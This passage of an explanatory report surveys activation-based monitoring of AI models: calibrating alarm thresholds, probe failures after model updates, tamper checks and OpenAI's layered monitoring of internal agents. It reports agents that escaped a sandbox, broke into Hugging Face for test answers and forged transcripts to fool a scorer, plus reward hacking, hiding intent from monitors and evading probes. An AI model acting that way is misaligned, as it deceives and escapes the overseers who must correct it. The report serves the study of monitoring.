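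The weaker guarantee limits the false positive rate on average over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. If k of n harmless answers in the sample would set off an alarm, the rule requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 100 answers and a 5% limit, k can be as high as 4, compared with 1 under the 95%-confidence rule above. The minimum sample is 19 answers instead of 59. This looser rule allows more detections, but the false positive rate at an operator's particular threshold may exceed the limit. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the 95%-confidence rule where a single violation would be serious and there is enough calibration data. An operator can instead set a limit on missed harm and accept the resulting false positive rate.

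In tests on mathematics answers and harmful conversations, both kinds of threshold kept false alarms within the set limits. They performed about as well as more complicated statistical tests and raised correct alarms earlier. The scores came from separate verifier models, not from activations. When the team replaced the mathematics verifier with the answering model's own token probabilities, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm limit of 30%. Calibration makes the false positive rate predictable, but it can't compensate for a weak signal. The calibration and test examples came from the same datasets, so these tests don't show what happens when traffic changes.

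### Gao's specification of a monitor claim

Gao applied the 95%-confidence rule to activation monitors in four settings and proposed eight things that any claim about a monitor should state. The table gives them for AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent uses tools whose results contain planted instructions.

| Part | What it states | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
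| Observability | What a text monitor could see at the same moment | Everything up to and including the tool result with the instruction |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor takes its reading | After the agent has received the tool result, before it acts |
| Unit | What counts as one case | Ten attempts at the same task |
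| Comparator | The text-based alternative | Word and character statistics, tool details, and three forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | Harmless attempts from 100 separate cases, with the 95%-confidence rule |
| Cost | What checks, alarms and errors cost | False alarms and missed attacks only; review and blocking costs unmeasured |

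Changing any of the eight changes the claim. For example, we can't conclude anything about harmful actions later in a task from a probe that predicts refusals before the answer.

Gao also grades results by how strong a claim they support. At the lowest level, a probe ranks unseen cases well, which shows that the activations contain a usable signal. To reach the next level, the probe must improve on a text monitor that sees the same information. The monitor counts as a valid alarm only at the top level, which requires a threshold fixed in advance that keeps false alarms within the limit on new data and meets a minimum detection rate, which Gao set at 80%.

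### What the audit found

One setting uses the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' study. In another, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The two agent settings are AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, where the monitor predicts whether an agent working in a customer-management program will fail its task. The table compares a text-only monitor with one that combines text and activations, with false positive rates on the test data in brackets.

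| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detected at the 5% setting | Detected at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations, text | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes conversations, combined | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
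| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Web agent, text | 0.850 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |
| Web agent, combined | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

An AgentDojo probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold fixed for the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. At the threshold for the 10% limit, it caught four.

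Part of the gap arises because the AUROC of 0.92 describes single attempts, while alarms are counted per case of ten attempts. A case counts as a false positive if any of its harmless attempts sets off the monitor, so the threshold has to be above the highest harmless score in nearly every case. Gao's main AgentDojo probe, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 on whole cases and caught two of the 38 at the 5% setting.

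Gao also recalculated the results for fewer attempts. At the 5% setting, the text monitor detected 36% of harmful cases with one attempt per case, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The counts are small (five of 14 cases with one attempt, two of 38 with ten), but the trend is what one would expect if false alarms compound across attempts. An operator whose agent retries failed tasks would need a different threshold from one whose agent runs each task once.

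At the 10% setting, the main probe caught 20 of the 38 cases but raised false alarms in 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result at least this bad would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores, and no calculation on the calibration data could have revealed that. False positive rates also varied by kind of task, which the average didn't show. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where its false positive rate was 14%.

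In the web-agent setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few for even the 10% limit. The rule therefore set no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count this as a zero false positive rate. Under the weaker guarantee that Schirmer and colleagues describe, 23 cases would have been enough to set a threshold at the 5% limit.

Activations did help in the other two settings. On high-stakes conversations, adding them raised detection at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). At the 10% setting, the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance. The text monitor there used only word statistics, so it is a weak comparison.

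The refusal result is better evidence, because that text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Activations added 11 points at the 5% setting (interval 8 to 14) and 4 points at the 10% setting (1 to 7). About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% setting was still 8 points on the 762 that did not. Neither setting reached the required 80% detection at both limits. Gao therefore grades both as improvements over a particular text monitor, but none of the four as a valid alarm.

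An additional experiment on the refusal data shows that a probe with a higher AUROC can perform worse at a given alarm threshold. Gao trained a monitor to rank well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC was 0.918, down from the original's 0.934, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao ran this experiment after seeing the test results, and a version trained for the 5% setting did worse than the original, so this isn't yet a reliable training method.

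The audit is small. Both agent tests used one 7-billion-parameter model and one layer, AgentDojo covered a single type of attack, and its 38 harmful cases were two fewer than the minimum Gao had set beforehand. The audit convincingly shows that a detector with a good AUROC can still make a useless alarm, but it can't show how often that happens.

### Thresholds on real users' prompts

The mismatch is larger in chat traffic than in AgentDojo. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to harmless prompts from real users. In one collection, MTK flagged 12 to 27% of the prompts, depending on the model, and the highest rate for any detector was 30%. In a second collection, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, the rate could reach about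 9% by chance, but most of the results were higher.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought the false positive rate back close to 5% but lowered detection. For an ordinary linear probe, average detection fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Published detection rates that use thresholds set on curated prompts may therefore overstate detection in live use, even when the test attacks are realistic.

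Scores for harmful prompts also shift between datasets. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of those in a dataset by other authors, because those prompts scored lower.

Adding examples of a missed attack to a monitor can weaken its detection of other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with examples built like the attacks it had missed. On Llama-3, detection of those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, average detection of the other kinds fell from 47% to about 10%, and detection of the targeted attacks fell too. A team that updates a monitor's examples therefore has to test it again on every kind of attack. The study used published jailbreaks,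 and an attacker who adapted to the detectors would presumably evade them more often.

### When the model changes and the probe does not

A threshold can also fail because the developer has changed the model, even if the traffic stays the same. *Staleness* is the accuracy a fixed probe loses after such a change. Duan (2026) measured it on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained linear probes on six layers to detect four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. There were five probes for each combination of model, property and layer. Duan then applied up to twelve updates to each model without retraining the probes. This gave 2,520 test cells, one for each combination of probe and update.

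The updates fall into two groups. *Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. In the table, a large drop means that AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and a failed probe is one whose AUROC ended below 0.70.

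| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
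| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Overall, quantisation caused large drops in about 2% of cells. Duan attributes this to quantisation being designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning can change its internal representations. Merging the LoRA matrices into the model or keeping them separate made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning itself and not from how the server applies it. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the activation pattern associated with refusal across 76 variants of seven open models. It also found that quantisation preserved the pattern best, with lower similarity after LoRA and full fine-tuning.

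Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained the models' handling of personal information, which may have shifted what those probes read. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always degrade its probe, since the refusal probes held up well even after fine-tuning on refusals.

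AUROC understates the damage here as well. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. For harmful requests, the detection rate fell by 10 points. These detection figures hold the false positive rate fixed, so they leave out any change in false alarms for an operator who keeps the old threshold. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes that read the model's answers and by 0.03 for probes that read prompts. The larger fall matters for systems that monitor answers as the model writes them.

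*Linear Probes Transfer* reports more encouraging results. It trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to successors of those models, which were either chat models or reasoning models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so a rotation that moves them mostly in other directions hardly affects the score.

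The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Duan's refusal probes, the most stable of the four, also used XSTest. Whether a probe still works after a model update may depend heavily on which property it detects. A stable AUROC also didn't guarantee a stable false alarm rate. On the reasoning models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 38 to 68% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 42% on the base models.

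### Repairing a probe without new labels

Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations for 42 cells, and they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was therefore still there, but in a direction that the old probe no longer read. *Label-free realignment* uses this fact to save the old probe:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and the new model, and pair up the activations at the layer the probe reads. Nobody has to label the prompts.
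2. Fit a matrix A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one.
3. In use, multiply each new activation x by A before scoring it, so that score = w·(Ax) + b.

Suppose the old probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −1, and raises an alarm when the score is above 0. Before fine-tuning, a harmful prompt produces the activation (2, 0), which scores 1. After fine-tuning, the same prompt produces (0, 2), which scores −1, so the monitor misses it. If the paired prompts show that the update rotated activations by 90 degrees, A reverses the rotation and maps (0, 2) back to (2, 0), which scores 1 again.

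Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. 105 didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. For personal information, the update had lowered the AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matrices fitted to wrongly paired prompts made the probes worse, as did random rotations, so the repair depends on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

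A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC, which is a generous criterion. Duan reports AUROC rather than the detection rate at a low false positive rate, so an operator would still need to set and test a new threshold after a repair. Realignment also needs the old model's activations, which means keeping its weights or storing activations for a set of reference prompts. The same matrix then works for every probe on a given layer.

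The models were small, at 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Duan doesn't claim that the rates apply to other models. The updates were also small compared with the step from one major model version to the next, which may change the number of layers or the width. If it does, the old probe can't run without a translation.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, offer one. They choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and replace each activation with its angles to the anchors' activations in the same model. For two activations u and v, the angle is

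angle = arccos[u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖)]

With 300 anchors, a probe takes 300 angles as input regardless of the model's size, and applying the same rotation to all activations leaves those angles unchanged. For a new model, the operator only has to run the anchors through it once, again without labels.

In a test like Duan's, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, these probes held up better than ordinary ones. They transferred less reliably between unrelated models. The average AUROC for detecting harmful content fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.88 to 0.84 on another, and the scores on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were only 0.58 and 0.67. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses when they measured detection at a 10% false positive rate. An anchored probe could provide some monitoring on the day a new model launches, but a developer would still want to train a probe for that model.

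Measuring every probe after every update takes work, so Duan also tried to predict which probes would degrade, using only information available before testing the updated model. If an operator could recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them by predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. Operators can use the ranking to decide which probes to test first, but those with low predicted risk still need testing.

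### Checking whether someone has altered the model

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training, and activations can help reveal the change. A company might download a supposedly standard open model that somebody has modified, or an insider might replace the weights on a server. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes AMS, a tool that checks a whole model in 10 to 40 seconds instead of scoring individual requests.

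AMS runs pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups as a direction, and measures how far apart the groups lie along it:

separation = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / pooled standard deviation

Models with intact safety training usually score above 3.5. Another check compares the model's direction with the one in a trusted copy. The model passes only if the cosine similarity is above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the separation has changed by less than 20%.

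| Change to the model | Example | Separation | Similarity to the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Llama-3.1-8B base model | 0.7 | Not reported |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | A modified Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3, down from 5.7 | 0.55 |
| The same aim with a different method | A modified Gemma-2-9B | 4.5, compared with 4.7 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned to comply | DarkIdol, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5 | Preserved |

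The separation check catches the first two models in the table. The modified Gemma passes, although it complied with all 20 harmful requests in a test set. Messenger counts this model as caught by the comparison with a trusted copy, but its similarity of 0.83 and its change in separation of about 15% would pass the stated rule. The similarity fell to 0.70 at some layers, so an operator would have to compare several layers. DarkIdol passes both checks but complies with 97% of harmful requests. Its fine-tuning apparently changed how the model responds to harmful requests but not how its middle layers represent them.

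AMS classified ten of 14 models correctly when Messenger set the limits without using data from the model being tested. It arguably got one of the other four right too, because it flagged an official Mistral chat model that turned out to comply with 95% of harmful requests. The measurements are rough, since each uses only 16 pairs of prompts, and most confidence intervals include the limit of 3.5. Quantisation changed the separation by at most 4.4% on the one model tested in detail, so the check should rarely mistake quantisation for tampering. A pass is weak reassurance, so the operator should also test the model's behaviour.

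An operator with a trusted copy of the model can use a more sensitive check. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the server compresses some of its activations into short fingerprints by multiplying them by a random matrix. A verifier replays the same tokens through the trusted copy and compares the results, allowing for ordinary rounding differences. Two output tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly. The check is stricter than necessary for a safety monitor, because it also reacts to changes that would barely affect a probe.

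A matching fingerprint shows only that the trusted model produces those activations when it reads the text. A dishonest provider could write the text with a different model and then run that text through the trusted one to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also check the choice of tokens. The server and the verifier use the same random seed for sampling, so an honest server picks the same token as the verifier more than 98% of the time. This check needs about 300 output tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, but the provider doesn't have to record activations.

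## What AI developers run in practice

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) is the most detailed public description of a live system that uses activation monitors. The system monitors AI agents working inside the company. Its first stage, which OpenAI calls layer 0, consists of activation probes. In layer 1, a language model reviews everything the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. The later stages are, in order, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

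The structure resembles the cascades that Google and Anthropic have tested for screening users' requests for misuse, but OpenAI's system monitors the company's own agents for *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI treats its safeguards for outside users of GPT-6 Astra separately, and its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also separates internal from external deployment. Results for the internal system are therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI monitors its customers' conversations.

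### What the random 5% measures

In an ordinary cascade, nobody takes a second look at the cases that the first monitor passes, so its misses stay invisible. A random sample makes it possible to estimate them. If the reviewer finds m incidents in a 5% sample of the unflagged cases, the best estimate for all the unflagged cases is m/0.05, or 20 times as many. With c confirmed incidents among the flagged cases, the probes' estimated detection rate is

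detection rate ≈ c / (c + m/0.05)

Suppose that one day the probes flag 10,000 of a million sessions, and the reviewer confirms 80 incidents among them. The reviewer also reads 5% of the unflagged sessions (49,500 of 990,000) and finds one incident. Scaling up gives an estimate of 20 missed incidents and a detection rate of 80/(80 + 20), or 80%. This estimate is uncertain because one incident in the sample is compatible with anything from 1 to about 111 missed incidents, which puts the detection rate between 42% and 99%. Thirty days with the same results would narrow the range to 74–86%.

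The random sample needed for this estimate accounts for more than 80% of the reviewer's work in this example. The estimate also counts only the misses that the reviewer recognises. If both the probes and the reviewer miss an agent's misbehaviour, it adds nothing to m, and the estimated detection rate comes out too high. OpenAI also audits internal traffic and has people attack the system, which could reveal some of these shared misses.

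### Results on recorded incidents

OpenAI tests the system on records of past incidents and on simulated attacks. The system flagged 79.6% of the recorded incidents as urgent, and the rest triggered a less urgent alert or none.

This figure describes all the layers together, and it is impossible to work back from it to the accuracy of the probes. If each incident were a single case and the probes flagged a share D of them, the share reaching the reviewer would be

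D + 0.05·(1 − D)

If D is 80%, 81% of incidents would reach the reviewer, and the later layers would have to treat 98% of those as urgent to produce the overall result. Perfect probes would produce the same result if the later layers treated only 79.6% of incidents as urgent.

The probes' contribution is even harder to see in long incidents. If the probes flagged nothing, an incident made up of 31 separately sampled cases would still reach the reviewer at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95³¹, which is also 79.6%.

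Past incidents are also a lenient test because OpenAI could only record the ones somebody noticed. Those that nobody noticed are probably harder to detect.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known incident began as a routine test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, internal-only research model could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. They communicated through an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. They then escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in that program and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

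Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, an attempt to get the test answers.

Monitoring was not running on this evaluation, so its accuracy made no difference. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the report's more specific claim that if the company's chain-of-thought monitor had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

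OpenAI has since run the recorded intrusion through its layered system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the sandbox escape. The result is encouraging about the system's overall speed, although its designers already knew about the incident. It is weak evidence for the probes. The earlier claim was about a monitor that reads text, which suggests that text alone might have been enough. A random 5% sample of the 700 agents would also have included about 35 of them, even if the probes had missed every one. Testing the probes on old transcripts also requires stored activations or the original model, whereas a text reviewer needs only the transcripts.

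How much a company's monitoring catches depends first on how much activity it covers:

overall detection rate = share of incidents covered × detection rate on those incidents

Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. They estimated that 75 to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. When the review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

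A system that caught 79.6% of the incidents it covered would catch 60 to 75% overall if incidents were spread evenly over the strongest models' traffic. The July intrusion suggests that they are not, since a cyberattack test with safeguards off is one of the likelier places for dangerous behaviour and was outside the monitor's coverage.

OpenAI's public statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations as part of explaining the incident. By December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during training and monitoring of internal deployment among the company's methods. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose six claims about monitors that independent evaluators should test inside AI companies. The first is that monitors run wherever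 the company uses its models internally, and the second is that they would detect a rogue deployment.

Someone also has to act on an alert. Jackson and Ford list several warnings that OpenAI had before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an automated security flag led another team to related evidence. An outage of the message board triggered a security incident on July 5, six days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI still needed another week after the attack to work out what was happening. An alarm from a probe in June might not have changed the outcome either.

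### What stored activations could have added

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than a million message board entries, too much to read, so they relied on Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis. An expert told Fortune (2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

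There is no sign that the investigators had any record of the models' internal states. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. A word search can't prove that OpenAI stored no such records, but investigators who had used them would presumably have mentioned them.

They also couldn't recompute the activations. METR said that it had no way to query the research model, and that OpenAI had told it the company's own researchers couldn't either. That model ran 95% of the agents, and OpenAI has since deactivated and quarantined it.

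The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete them because they believed an automated scorer would read them. METR found successful forgeries, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

Logged probe scores would have helped the investigators decide what to read first. Even a mediocre probe for deception or cheating could have ranked the 1,300 transcripts, and a false alarm would have meant only some extra reading. The scores would also have been recorded as the model processed each token, before anyone could edit the transcript.

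Raw activations could have exposed the edits themselves. An investigator would replay a suspect transcript through the model and compare the resulting activations with the stored ones. Where someone had changed the text, the two would start to differ by more than rounding error. The quarantined model would only process recorded text, without writing anything or using tools, so this should be much less risky than letting it act again.

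Without the model, investigators could still have run existing probes on the stored activations, or trained new ones on transcripts they had already labelled. For a model like the 70-billion-parameter example, one layer's activations for all 1,300 transcripts would take about 2.1 TB, assuming 100,000 tokens per transcript. That is a modest amount for an AI company, but the company would have had to store the activations before knowing that anything was wrong. The archive would also need to be out of the agents' reach, since they had already compromised one internal system.

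Such records would probably not have settled what the agents intended. Henry, who favours activation monitoring and builds probes, says his probes detect the presence of concepts rather than intent. He also quotes a December 2025 assessment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, all of which were involved in the July incident.

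### Google's and Anthropic's live probes

Google has published more about its experiments than about its live system. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, but the error rates they give come from test sets, not live traffic.

In Anthropic's shadow deployment on live traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Nearly all of the traffic was presumably harmless, so the probe's false positive rate must have been close to this flag rate. The detection rate can't be inferred from it, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained. With Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic also introduced six probes to track different forms of cyber misuse.

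Anthropic's *system cards*, the documents it publishes about the testing of each model, also describe using activations to audit a model before release. The work on Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders is one example. Henry describes an earlier one from the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, but in more than 80 of them its output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. They derived one from the difference between describing a scenario as fictional and describing it as real.

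They then reduced those directions in the activations while the model worked, a technique called *steering*. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Random directions had no such effect. Even the highest rate did not exceed the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded Sonnet of its principles.

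The experiment shows that a developer can learn something from activations that a clean test result doesn't show. But the researchers chose the scenarios and could repeat them as often as they liked, which is very different from continuously monitoring live use.

### Goodfire's commercial monitors

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic built probes for their own models. Goodfire has offered activation monitors commercially since October 2026, based on its own study of reward hacking. It claims that they detect 93% of reward hacking on Kimi K3 and cost about $185 per million exchanges. It estimates that using a language model as the monitor would cost about $200,000 for the same number.

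The large difference in cost is plausible, but the exact ratio depends on the comparison. At $200,000 per million, the language model costs 20 cents per exchange. A cheaper model or shorter exchanges would reduce that. Most operators would also want a language model to check the probe's alarms, which changes the total:

| Share of exchanges that the language model reads | Cost per million exchanges |
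|---|---|
| None | $185 |
| 1% | $2,185 |
| 5.5%, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment | $11,185 |
| All, without a probe | $200,000 |

Even at 5.5%, the cascade costs about one eighteenth as much as having the language model read everything. Almost all of that cost comes from the language model, so an operator would save far more by reducing the probe's false alarms than by making the probe cheaper to run.

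Goodfire notes that Anthropic recently examined 481 million transcripts while investigating cybersecurity incidents. If each transcript cost as much to score as one exchange, scoring them all would cost about $89,000 with a probe and about $96 million with a language model. Transcripts can be much longer than one exchange, which would raise both figures.

The 93% detection rate means little without a false positive rate. Suppose the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs. If half of all runs contained reward hacking, the low end of the range Goodfire measured on agent benchmarks, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. If only one run in a thousand contained reward hacking, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The monitors therefore seem better suited to training runs and benchmarks, where reward hacking is common, than to finding rare misconduct among ordinary users.

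No outside test of the commercial monitors appears to be public. Kimi K3's weights are available to anyone, so an independent group could in principle run such a test, although Henry points out that examining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of computing power.

Customers who reach a closed model through its developer's interface can't monitor its activations, because the interface doesn't supply them. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations instead. That might detect a harmful request, since both models have to interpret the same words. It would reveal much less about a purpose that only the closed model had learned.

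### Keeping monitor results out of training

OpenAI keeps its monitors' results out of the individual rewards that a model receives in training, because a model penalised for detected misbehaviour can increase its reward either by behaving better or by avoiding detection.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning led it to hide its intent and did not stop most of its misbehaviour.

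An invented example shows why this happens. An honest attempt at a difficult task earns 0.4 points on average, a successful cheat earns 1 point, and the developer subtracts 1 point whenever the monitor catches the cheat.

| What the model does | Chance that the monitor catches it | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
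| Cheats and reveals it in its reasoning | 90% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cheats and leaves it out of its reasoning | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, training rewards cheating but gives the model no reason to conceal it. Adding the penalty makes concealed cheating earn the most, so the developer loses the evidence of the problem. A penalty of 10 points would make honesty the best choice here, since concealed cheating would earn nothing on average. But if the model found a way to cheat that the monitor caught only 1% of the time, cheating that way would again earn 0.9 points on average.

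The same reasoning applies to probes, even though a model doesn't select its activations the way it selects words. Training strengthens whatever produces more reward, including changes that move activations away from the direction a probe reads. Henry cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, which required access to the probe or control over training. Outside attackers often have neither, but a developer that put its own probe into the reward would accidentally create the same conditions.

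The incentive to cheat remains even when the monitor is kept out of the reward, but a developer can use the monitor's alarms to find and correct it. Goodfire proposes pausing training runs when a monitor detects reward hacking, then repairing the broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage it. In the example, closing the loophole would make honest work the best strategy regardless of what the monitor could detect.

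Even then, a developer that repeatedly changes its training until the alarms stop may end up selecting a model that evades the monitor. This selection pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every attempt, and a second monitor that plays no part in these decisions could help reveal such evasion.

### What developers have not published

Public knowledge of these systems consists of a few measurements and a larger number of statements by the companies that built them.

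| System | Disclosed | Measured | Asserted by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents | Probes as the first layer; a random 5% of unflagged activity reviewed | 79.6% of recorded incidents caught as urgent by the whole system; coverage estimated by outsiders | The safeguards used in production would have detected the July intrusion |
| Google's probes on Gemini | Misuse probes on public versions | Error rates on test sets | The live deployment has been successful |
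| Anthropic's probes on Claude | Cyber misuse probes; a probe and classifier tested on live traffic | 5.5% of traffic sent to the classifier; 0.05% flagged by the whole system | The flagged queries were harmless |
| Goodfire's commercial monitors | Monitors for reward hacking on sale | No public outside test | 93% detection on Kimi K3; about $185 per million exchanges |

No developer appears to have published measured detection and false positive rates for its probes alone on live traffic. OpenAI's random sample already produces the data to estimate them. OpenAI could report the number of flagged and unflagged cases, and how many incidents the reviewer found in each group, without revealing what the probes look for.

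Outside assessors might supply some of these figures. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 with four independent organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Because Goodfire sells probes, its assessment of OpenAI's probes would be more convincing with a second opinion.

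Developers also don't appear to have published whether they keep activations, or for how long. Outsiders can't tell whether a company scores activations and discards them, logs the scores, or stores the activations themselves. That choice would determine what investigators could examine after another incident like the one in July, and it determines how much information derived from users' conversations remains on a company's servers.

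## Privacy, retention and the law

A company that deletes a conversation but keeps the model's activations from it may still hold most of its content, because researchers can now turn activations back into text. How much they can recover depends on what the company stored and who has the model's weights.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Early work on recovering text studied *embeddings*, single vectors that each represent a whole text. Companies use them for search, and some keep the vectors without the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes a method that guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stored vector and revises the guess. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and 89% of the full names in a set of clinical notes.

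Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial embeddings of texts 60 to 80 characters long. Ignoring capitalisation, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For Mistral's embeddings, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and many health prompts may be easy to guess because they use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes warn that organisations that store only embeddings to minimise data may still be keeping recoverable text.

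An activation log contains much more than an embedding, because it has a vector for every token.

### Why activations identify the prompt

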